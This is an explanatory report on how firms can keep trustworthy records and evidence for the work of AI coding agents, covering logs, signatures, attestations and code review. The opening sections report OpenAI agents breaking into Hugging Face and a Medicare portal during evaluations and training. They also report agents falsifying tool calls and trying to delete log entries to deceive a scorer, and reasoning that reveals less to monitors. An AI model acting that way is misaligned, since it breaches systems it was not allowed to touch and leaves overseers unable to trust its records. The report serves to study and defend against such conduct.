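In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, six days on its premises to examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

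Because the board and the transcripts were separate records, the investigators could use one to check the other. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A bank could likewise sample downloads from its network log and look for each one in the agents' session logs.

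Some of the gaps came from resets of the agents' environments, and some transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. The transcripts recorded only when each run started and ended, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The integrity of the logs was also in doubt. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify or delete entries. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but they can't rule out that an agent successfully hid a change. They also think it unlikely, though possible, that agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

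OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This claim covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed, and the outside investigators didn't check it.

The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

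OpenAI identified its agents' role by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. Its responders found credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Because the two organisations recorded the same events separately, their combined records are much stronger evidence than either log alone.

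The worst failure was in reading the records and acting on them. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using such a board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.
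- The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected them to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A better hash chain would not have helped the company recognize those signs or act on them.

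Even a complete log may not explain why an agent behaved as it did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to read full transcripts, run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. A bank that uses a hosted agent can't provide this access to the model on its own, so its contract would need to specify what the provider will keep and share after an incident.

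### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in training accessed files without authorisation on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older training and evaluation runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a record of the access for about eight weeks before anyone recognised what it meant.

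OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access, when it emailed a public inbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email the next day, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government's own systems had not flagged the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why.

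OpenAI says that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Finding none is good evidence that no access occurred if the log would have recorded it, but much weaker evidence if the log has gaps. OpenAI's statement also has some separate support, because BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to the government, the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records.

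A bank can measure how promptly it reads its logs. It could have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action, such as opening a decoy file of customer data, and time how long staff take to respond.

### Written reasoning as a record

A transcript may also include the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts. In the Hugging Face case, some agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and then explained why they would join it anyway. OpenAI says that its models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. When OpenAI later reviewed past training and evaluation runs, it discovered, with the help of this reasoning, that cheating had become more common during training.

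At the invented bank, the reasoning might show that the agent had misread the requirement. That would help an investigator understand the session-key fault in a way that a list of edited files could not.

But the model writes its own reasoning, so the reasoning is testimony too. An admission is a useful lead that an investigator can check against the tool calls. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence, because a model can act for reasons it doesn't write down. This problem may be growing. OpenAI's September 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra showed that Astra's reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which lowers its monitorability, or how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. If the bank replaced Sol with Astra and its monitor then flagged fewer sessions, the agent might be behaving better or just revealing less.

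The bank may not get the agent's full reasoning anyway, because some providers give customers only a summary. Even Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the raw text, could include only thirty verbatim snippets in their public report.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Kainan and Hershman, following this year's amendments, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under certain EU product-safety laws. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

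These duties apply to a high-risk system in operation and don't automatically extend to the tools used to build it. If an agent writes a bank's AI credit-scoring system, the scoring system must be able to keep logs, but Article 12 doesn't require a record of the agent's coding session. The payment service in the invented example isn't an AI system, so Article 12 doesn't apply to it.

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that FDA rules require. Section 11.10(e) calls for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of the operator actions that create, change or delete those records. A change must not obscure earlier information, and the firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and make it available to FDA. If a device maker must keep a record of who approved a software change, the trail must include edits to that record, but it generally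 doesn't have to include a web page that the agent read while writing the code. The text refers to "operator" entries, which leaves open how a firm should record an agent that acts through a person's account.

Neither provision lists the model version, the prompt or the tool results among the things to record, or requires a hash chain, an independent count of events or a deadline for reading the log. OWASP, a software-security organisation, has a more specific voluntary standard for an AI system's security-critical actions, under which logs should include the approver, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. For everything else, a regulated firm has to define its own session record and be ready to justify it.

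### Secrets and personal data

A fuller log can do more damage if it leaks. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were prompts from the developer. The rest were the agent's messages and commands, because agents repeat secrets they have seen. Many of the matches may be false alarms, but 208 were high-confidence matches to five different tokens.

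To keep secrets out of its log, Soei discards prompts, commands, tool output and file contents before it stores anything, and a search of the resulting record found no secrets. However, an investigator with only that record couldn't read the output of a failed test, or find the planted passage on a web page that led the agent to tie payment keys to the session. Filtering out only the secrets would preserve more, but filters that look for known patterns will miss unusual secrets. The bank should also give its agents short-lived credentials, so that a leaked one soon stops working.

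Deleting a customer's personal data from a log entry changes the entry and breaks the hash chain. The bank can avoid this by storing the sensitive content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the content without invalidating the chain. Before hashing, it should add a long random value to the content, and later delete that value along with the content. Otherwise, someone could recover a card number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

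After the deletion, an auditor can still confirm that the entry existed but can no longer read its content. The bank therefore has to set a retention period for the content before it knows which sessions will matter. A 30-day limit would have erased the record of the Medicare access about a month before OpenAI looked for it.

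## What does signing a result add?

Anyone who edits a record can also recompute its hash, but making a digital signature requires a secret key. Suppose the invented bank's auditor receives a signed file of payment test results.

### From key pair to verification

The signer's software generates two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who might need to check a signature. The software hashes the file to get its digest, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature.

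RSA, a widely used signature method, also works with small numbers, such as a public key of (33, 3), a private key of 7 and a file digest of 4.

1. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
2. The auditor raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
3. The auditor hashes the file she received. If its digest is also 4, the signature is valid.

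If someone had changed "failed" to "passed", the file's digest would be different, perhaps 9, and the check would fail. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can feasibly factor.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes, but not that the content is true. An employee could sign "all tests passed" without running any tests, and a thief with a copy of the key could do the same. The auditor also needs a reliable way to know whose public key she has.

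### An attestation for the retry feature

An attestation is a signed statement that binds a claim, such as a test result, to an identified artifact. The bank could build one for the retry feature from these parts:

| Part | What the bank records | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Digest of the exact commit | To tie the result to one version |
| Test suite | Digest of all the test files | To know which tests ran |
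| Environment | Digest of the container, with compiler options and dependencies | To judge whether the result applies in production |
| Command | The full test command | To see whether it left any tests out |
| Result | 412 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped | To compare with the release rule |
| Signer | The test server's key, not the agent's | To know who endorsed the result |
| Time | Start and end of the run | To spot an old result |

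Evidence can stop applying when the environment changes. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) ties each piece of evidence to an exact artifact and to conditions such as the compiler, its options and the dependencies. In the Bun port, for example, a test on a debug build would have missed a fault that existed only in release builds.

in-toto, an open framework for software supply chains, provides a standard format for such statements. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which is the artifact, and a predicate, which holds the details of the claim. The code's digest would be the bank's subject, and most of the other parts would go in the predicate. Verifiers match the subject only by its digest, so giving another file the name "payment-service" achieves nothing. A signed envelope around the statement identifies the signer.

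Before release, an automated gate should check the signature against a list of approved signers, compute the digest of the code about to ship, and compare that digest with the attestation's subject. Kainan and Hershman note that GitHub counts a required check as satisfied when it reports "skipped" or "neutral". The gate therefore has to report a failure when the attestation is missing.

The attestation exposes some substitutions but not others:

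| Substitution | Exposed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching the result to another commit | Yes | The code's digest doesn't match |
| Changing "1 failed" to "0 failed" | Yes | The signature doesn't match the edited statement |
| Running a smaller test suite | Only if the gate knows the approved suite's digest | The signature is valid for either suite |
| Writing weak tests | No | A digest identifies the tests but doesn't measure their quality |
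| Taking over the test server | No | The attacker can sign a false result with the real key |
| Running the suite ten times and submitting the best run | No | The submitted result is genuine |

Goswami gives an example of weak tests from an AI-written version of the game Pong. Under a new requirement, the horizontal part of the ball's velocity had to be at least 0.5 of its speed. The actual figure was 0.481, but all 21 existing tests passed, and a signature on that test run would still have been valid.

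Selective reporting is harder to spot. Suppose the retry feature sometimes lets two servers debit the same account, and the test for this fails in half of all runs. The chance of at least one pass in ten runs is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Someone could submit that pass as a true, signed result and delete the results of the other runs. To prevent this, the test server should number each run and record its start before anyone knows the result, in a log the agent cannot change or delete.

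### Who can use the signing key

Running the tests means running the agent's code. If the signing key is on the same machine, that code may be able to read the key and use it to sign anything. The same problem arises in a build, which turns source code into the package that a firm installs.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that deals with this. Its current version, 1.2, has four build levels based on provenance, a record of how a platform built a package. SLSA's *Build* sets out these requirements:

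| Build level | Requirement | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance exists | The producer documented the build, though forging the record is trivial |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Nobody tampered with the package after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Nobody tampered with the build itself, short of an attack beyond most adversaries |

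Version 1.2 also has a source track, which covers how a commit entered the repository. Its records show whether branch protection was on, whether the change met the review rules and which identities took part. At Bashi AI, such records could have shown that agents had switched off branch protection, but not who actually gave the disputed approvals.

Sigstore is a free service that lets developers sign artifacts without having to protect a long-term key. The signer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate for a key that lasts only a few minutes. Sigstore then enters the signature in a transparency log, a public record that uses hashes to make later changes detectable. An entry is evidence that a particular identity signed a particular artifact at about the recorded time. Account owners can also find signatures they didn't make, but only if they check the log.

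### Signed malware from TanStack

TanStack publishes open-source libraries for web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The releases took just six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA (2026) describes how the attack worked:

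1. The attacker proposed a change from a separate copy of the project. A misconfigured workflow ran the attacker's code with the real project's permissions.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow later reused.
3. During a release, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from memory. The attacker used it to sign packages through Sigstore and publish them.

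The attestations were valid and correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and build platform. A customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the malware, which stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. The attack also hit Grafana Labs, whose *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that outside investigators searched its logs and found no tampering with the code it delivers to users.

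Several reports said the packages had valid Build L3 attestations. The SLSA project replies that npm's provenance reaches only L2, which doesn't require isolation, and that an L3 platform would have blocked this attack. The project is defending its own specification, but the L3 requirements do rule out both the shared cache and the exposed token. It also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes every check.

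The signatures still showed that the malicious packages came from TanStack's own release workflow, so investigators could discount an impostor's repository or a swap after the build. They also pointed to that workflow's records, which showed that both runs that published malware had failed because a test step caught a problem. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

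Something similar could happen at the bank if the agent's experimental runs share a cache with the release system. A bad file left in the cache could end up in a properly signed release, so the agent wouldn't need to steal a key.

### Rebuilding instead of trusting the signer

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same package, byte for byte. The bank's auditor can then build the approved commit on her own machine and compare digests. If the digests match, she no longer has to rely on the build server's record of how it made the package. To go undetected, an attacker would have had to corrupt both builds in the same way.

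This would have helped against the TanStack attack, since an independent rebuilder wouldn't have used the poisoned cache and would have produced a different package. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a compiler that inserts the current time, so the bank has to remove those differences first. A match doesn't show that the source is any good. Both builds would contain the session-key fault, and the same malicious library if the source specified one.

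The auditor can check a test result by running the signed command in the pinned environment. If a test fails half the time, five reruns have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure, which also makes selective reporting much riskier. When she has access to the code and tests, I think a rerun is better evidence than the bank's signature. The signature is still worth having because the bank can't quietly change its original claim later.

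### From the agent's session to the commit

Build provenance usually starts from a commit and describes how a platform turned it into a package, so it leaves out how the commit was made. Kainan and Hershman's Agentic Process Evidence, from October 2026, would cover that earlier stage with a signed in-toto statement.

The statement's subject is the commit. The predicate lists the harness, an accountable owner, and the digest and location of each session log. It can also list the models, the tools, the reviewers and the policy documents the agent received. If the bank later learns that one tool was malicious, it could search for every session that used it and find the affected commits, which ordinary build provenance doesn't allow.

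The proposal also includes "alignment evidence", a second signed statement recording whether the sessions followed the bank's policies. For policies written in ordinary language, a language model might make that judgement. The signature would preserve the verdict and identify the evaluator, but the verdict could still be wrong.

A signed reviewer field does not by itself establish that the review was independent. In the paper's example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. The record shows this, so a bank that requires independent review could have its gate reject any commit where the two fields match.

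The design has no reported use yet, and it suits the commercial interests of JFrog, which employs its authors. Their example stores the session logs in Artifactory, a JFrog product. They also note that the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged messages through an internal copy of Artifactory. The bank would therefore have to keep its evidence store separate from any system its agents use for ordinary work.

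### When the auditor can't rerun the evaluation

A model provider may refuse to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up the model. An evaluator may want to keep the test questions secret so the provider can't train on them. Two methods let an outsider check a score without seeing the weights or the questions, though both cost more than an ordinary test run.

One way to sign a result uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a computer that is meant to stop even the administrator from reading or altering what's inside. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key from the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the provider loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests, then publishes the score and hashes of the model,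 test code and data in a transparency log.

The researchers ran three benchmarks on a small Llama 3.1 model. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor (GPU). A similar ordinary processor cost $2.61. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU, so it leaves out the cost of the enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit, so the signed score applies only to the compressed version. That version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU.

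Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. The hardware has since improved, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects a model across several GPUs. But the auditor must still trust the chip's manufacturer and examine the software behind the hashes. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, so an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed its hash.

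The second method relies on a mathematical proof instead of trust in the chip. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues have the provider publish a hash of the weights and a proof that the model with that hash produced the stated outputs. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it doesn't reveal the weights. A customer can later ask for another proof to confirm that the service still runs the evaluated model.

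Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to prove one inference and 2.4 seconds to verify it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that proves up to 174 tokens a minute for a model with 124 million parameters. At that rate, proving an agent session of a million tokens would take about four days, and coding agents use far larger models.

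The time needed to produce such proofs may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would cut the time for the same session to a little over five hours. That claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

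This kind of proof also covers only the model's calculations. A coding score depends on the harness and the tests that ran against each patch, so someone would have to prove or attest to those steps separately. The bank owns the code and tests for the retry feature, so it can let the auditor rerun the tests instead.

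## How much assurance does human review add?

On 2 April 2026, FDA warned Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, about its use of AI. According to *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), the firm had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures, and the master production or control records that set out how to make each product. It had not reviewed these documents to ensure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a firm's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures.

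The firm had also distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a production process reliably gives the intended result. The firm told investigators that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. If the firm resumes production and uses AI for such work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the agent's output.

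The FDA letter concerns manufacturing documents under drug rules, so it sets no standard for reviewing code. It also describes insects in the facility and untested ingredients, so AI was only one of the firm's problems. But the firm remained responsible for documents that an agent had written, and a software firm should expect the same. In Eglovitch (2026), *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, an attorney reads the letter as an objection to the lack of review, not to drafting with AI, and adds that nobody at the firm knew enough to recognise the agent's mistakes. A reviewer could have noticed the missing validation only by knowing that the rules required it. Likewise, a reviewer at the invented bank who reads only the retry code and its tests could overlook a missing test.

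### What an approval record proves

Reviewers look for defects, and they also take responsibility for accepting a change. An approval record proves at most that someone took responsibility. Suppose a record shows that a senior engineer's account approved the retry feature at 14:05. If the bank can also show that she controlled the account and had the authority to approve, it knows who accepted the change. It still doesn't know whether she read the code or whether the code contains the session-key fault. At Bashi AI, the records weren't enough to establish who had made the decision.

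Approval times help an auditor detect inadequate review more than they help confirm that someone read the change. An approval two minutes after a 2,000-line change arrives is good evidence that nobody read all of it. If the approval comes after two hours, the reviewer may have spent that time on other work, so the delay is only weak evidence of a full reading.

Approval without comprehension can still establish responsibility, since a bank can hold the engineer to her approval whether or not she understood the change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call such approval meaningless, which is closer to the truth for finding defects. Responsibility can also encourage reviewers to look for defects. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation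 bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated output.

One proposal is to test comprehension directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible must explain it without AI help, showing a deep understanding of its design, its behaviour and how they produced it. If they fail, the work and any release that depends on it stop until they fix the problem. The proposal is for AI labs, but a bank could use the same method on a sample of approved changes. For example, an engineer who can't say whom a payment key belongs to has not usefully reviewed the retry feature.

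An improvement that takes less effort is to have the reviewer record what she checked. An auditor has nothing to test if she writes only "Approved", but can compare "I retried a payment after a new login and found one debit" with the test server's log.

### Twice as many changes

Review also takes time, and coding agents increase the amount of code that needs it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business-software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

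Total volume grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment. A careful reviewer may find nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. Reviewers also don't seem to have reviewed AI-written changes less closely than others. After the mandate, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

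Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. A revert undoes an earlier change, so a flat rate is evidence against a sudden rise in failures that developers notice quickly and choose to undo. It doesn't cover faults that nobody has noticed or that developers repair with a new change. The session-key fault, for example, might produce no revert until customers complained about double charges. The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays flat. In an invented example, if 1% of changes are reverts and monthly volume rises from 1,000 changes to 3,100, reverts rise from 10 a month to 31.

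The rate doesn't show that the lost human review was worthless either, because AI review began at the same time. He et al. found no sign that developers opened more bug fixes soon after AI-written changes, but they could link fixes to changes only by author and repository. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out slower damage.

Some projects seem to choose which changes to review based on perceived risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined open-source projects that merge some changes without review. Among agent-written changes, 25% of bug fixes, 41% of refactoring changes (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 69% of test changes received no review. If a bank relies on agent-written tests to accept the agent's other changes, those tests may deserve more attention than the code, even though they look safe to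 skip because they don't run in production.

### Working code that its owner doesn't understand

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer-science students to build a small web game. The study compared an agent that edited the students' code directly with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students using the chatbot therefore had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code without seeing all of it, and extended the game with only the chatbot to help.

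The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but their average score on the questions was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a gap conventionally considered large. Their advantage also largely disappeared in the extension task. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let edits through automatically. However, these groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had also done better on a test of prior knowledge.

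The participants were students using an older model, and they were directing an agent rather than reviewing a colleague's work. Balepur and colleagues didn't measure how many defects the participants found. Their result supports a narrower point about approval, that a developer can watch a feature work and honestly approve it without knowing how the code behaves.

### Do reviewers find the defects?

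There is less evidence on defect detection. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that a bank may benefit more from keeping changes small than from labelling them as AI-written.

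Developers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for them. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% said they would block a human-written one. These are stated intentions, and the rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company shows that people may act differently under a heavy workload.

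Neither study gives the share of defects in an agent's changes that a professional reviewer catches. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and automation bias in this kind of review. A bank can estimate its own rate by planting faults in copies of real changes, mixing them into the normal review queue and blocking them from release. If reviewers caught 12 of 20, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. This is imprecise, but the bank would learn less about its rate from approval records, however many it had.

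### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

Some people who approve code can't read it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handled access control, backups and audits in the background. The account is based on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records.

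The operator described each feature and approved a plan before the main agent wrote the code. The change then went through the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that hadn't seen the development conversation. She tried the result in staging, a private copy of the system, before deciding whether to release it. For hard decisions, she put the same question to models from several providers without showing any of them the others' answers. She also approved the lessons that agents carried into later sessions. The agents had no access to production data.

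She didn't trust a test merely because it passed. She had targeted failures recreated to confirm that the matching tests failed, much as in mutation testing. Even so, the checks went wrong in several ways:

- Some backup monitors checked proxies, such as whether an intermediate step had happened, without establishing that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and produced no failure.
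- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks dropped out of the total. If 90 of 100 checks report and all 90 pass, such a report gives 100%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The operator could judge a page by using it, but she could learn about a backup only from other software, so most of these failures occurred where she couldn't see the outcome herself. A bank with expert programmers could have the same problem. Suppose its monitor treats any two 50-euro debits within a minute as a double charge and automatically refunds one. A customer who paid two friends 50 euros each would then have one payment reversed. A safer monitor would compare debits with payment keys, report how many payments it examined, and alert a person before moving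 money.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside references that nobody had consulted while developing the checks: two OWASP lists of security risks, a list of common software weaknesses, and provisions of the US health-privacy rules. The existing checks covered 69 of 84 items (82.1%). The project had therefore developed checks on many recognised concerns, but this doesn't establish that the platform is secure, because 15 items had no check and a check on the right subject can still fail to work, as the backup monitors did. Although nobody consulted the references, they are public, so the models may have learned from them in training.

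The case covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group, so it can't show that her method reduced defects. The researchers also didn't assess whether the platform complied with the law. The case does show that someone who can't read the code may still control what enters production, and that the quality of the evidence she receives limits how effective that control can be.

### AI reviewers

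An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and a firm can afford to run one on every change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after using stronger tests and a further check of the labels. The models reviewed the patches at three levels of effort, and could read the repository and run their own tests.

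| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If about 17% of incoming patches are wrong, about 9% of the patches that reviewer accepts would still be wrong. This is a useful improvement for 12 cents a review, but far too weak for a bank to drop its other checks. Asking the same reviewer again may not help much, since none of 20 repeated reviews by Opus changed its verdict. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches, six of them wrong, without using its reasoning step.

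The true error rates may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require what the failing test checks. An AI model also made that judgement. Without those 32 patches, the evidence that more effort helps is much weaker. Two of the three researchers work for a firm whose product uses AI review to gate changes, although the results are not favourable to such gates.

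An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug per function. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. In all five reviews of a function that interpolates rates, the reviewer criticised an assumption about sorting, missed that the interpolation method was wrong and declared the code correct. The range stayed wide with four models from three families, so switching providers may not fix the problem.

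Models may be getting better at checking their own work. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) reports that in October 2024 GPT-4o was far worse at finding security flaws in its own code than in code from users, but that by September 2025 three models did almost as well on AI-written code. It's hard to tell how often the models that write and review code share blind spots in practice because, as *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes, public records lack both the models' identities and a reliable list of the defects.

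### Decisions that don't require reading every line

When a change is too long to read, a person can still judge:

- **The requirement.** "At most one debit per user and key, however often the user logs in" fits on one line, and someone who knows payments can say whether it's right.
- **A critical case.** The reviewer can start a payment in staging, let the session expire, log in again, retry and look at the balance. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.2% named their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, against 28.5% for a human-written one.
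- **The few lines that matter most.** The code that decides whom a key belongs to may take up 20 lines of a 3,000-line change. If the agent points to those lines, the reviewer can alter them and confirm that a test fails.
- **The evidence.** For each check, the reviewer can ask what it observed, whether it ran, and whether missing results would be visible.
- **The agent's authority.** A manager can decide which systems an agent or monitor may change without asking.

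Trying a feature in staging won't reveal a rare case in which two servers debit the same account at once, and few people would spot it by reading the code. For that case, the reviewer has to rely on concurrency tests or the database rule that refuses a second debit, and her approval should name which one she relied on. He and colleagues also advise firms to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. A person should still review any change to the payment service's rule on who owns a key.

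## What more is needed before a change that passed its checks can be released?

Suppose the bank has fixed the session-key fault. The new version passes every test, an engineer has approved it and the signatures match. The customer could still pay twice if the bank has asked for the wrong thing or misjudged the conditions in which the software will run. Sion and April analyse this problem using four elements:

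- *R*, the requirement, is what people need. The customer needs to pay once.
- *S*, the specification, is what the bank wrote down, such as "at most one debit per user and key".
- *W* is what the bank assumes about the environment, for example that the app sends the same key with every attempt.
- *P* is the program.

Two conditions then have to hold, where ⊨ means "guarantees":

*P* ⊨ *S*  and  *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*

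The program has to meet the specification, and the specification and the assumptions together have to give people what they need. If the app creates a new key whenever the phone restarts, the service can meet its specification and still charge the customer twice, because one of the assumptions is false.

### Four gaps between intent and production

Sion and April describe four places where this chain can break:

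| Gap | What may not match | Example | Can checking close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and the specification | The specification covers only retries within one login | No, someone who knows what customers need has to judge the specification |
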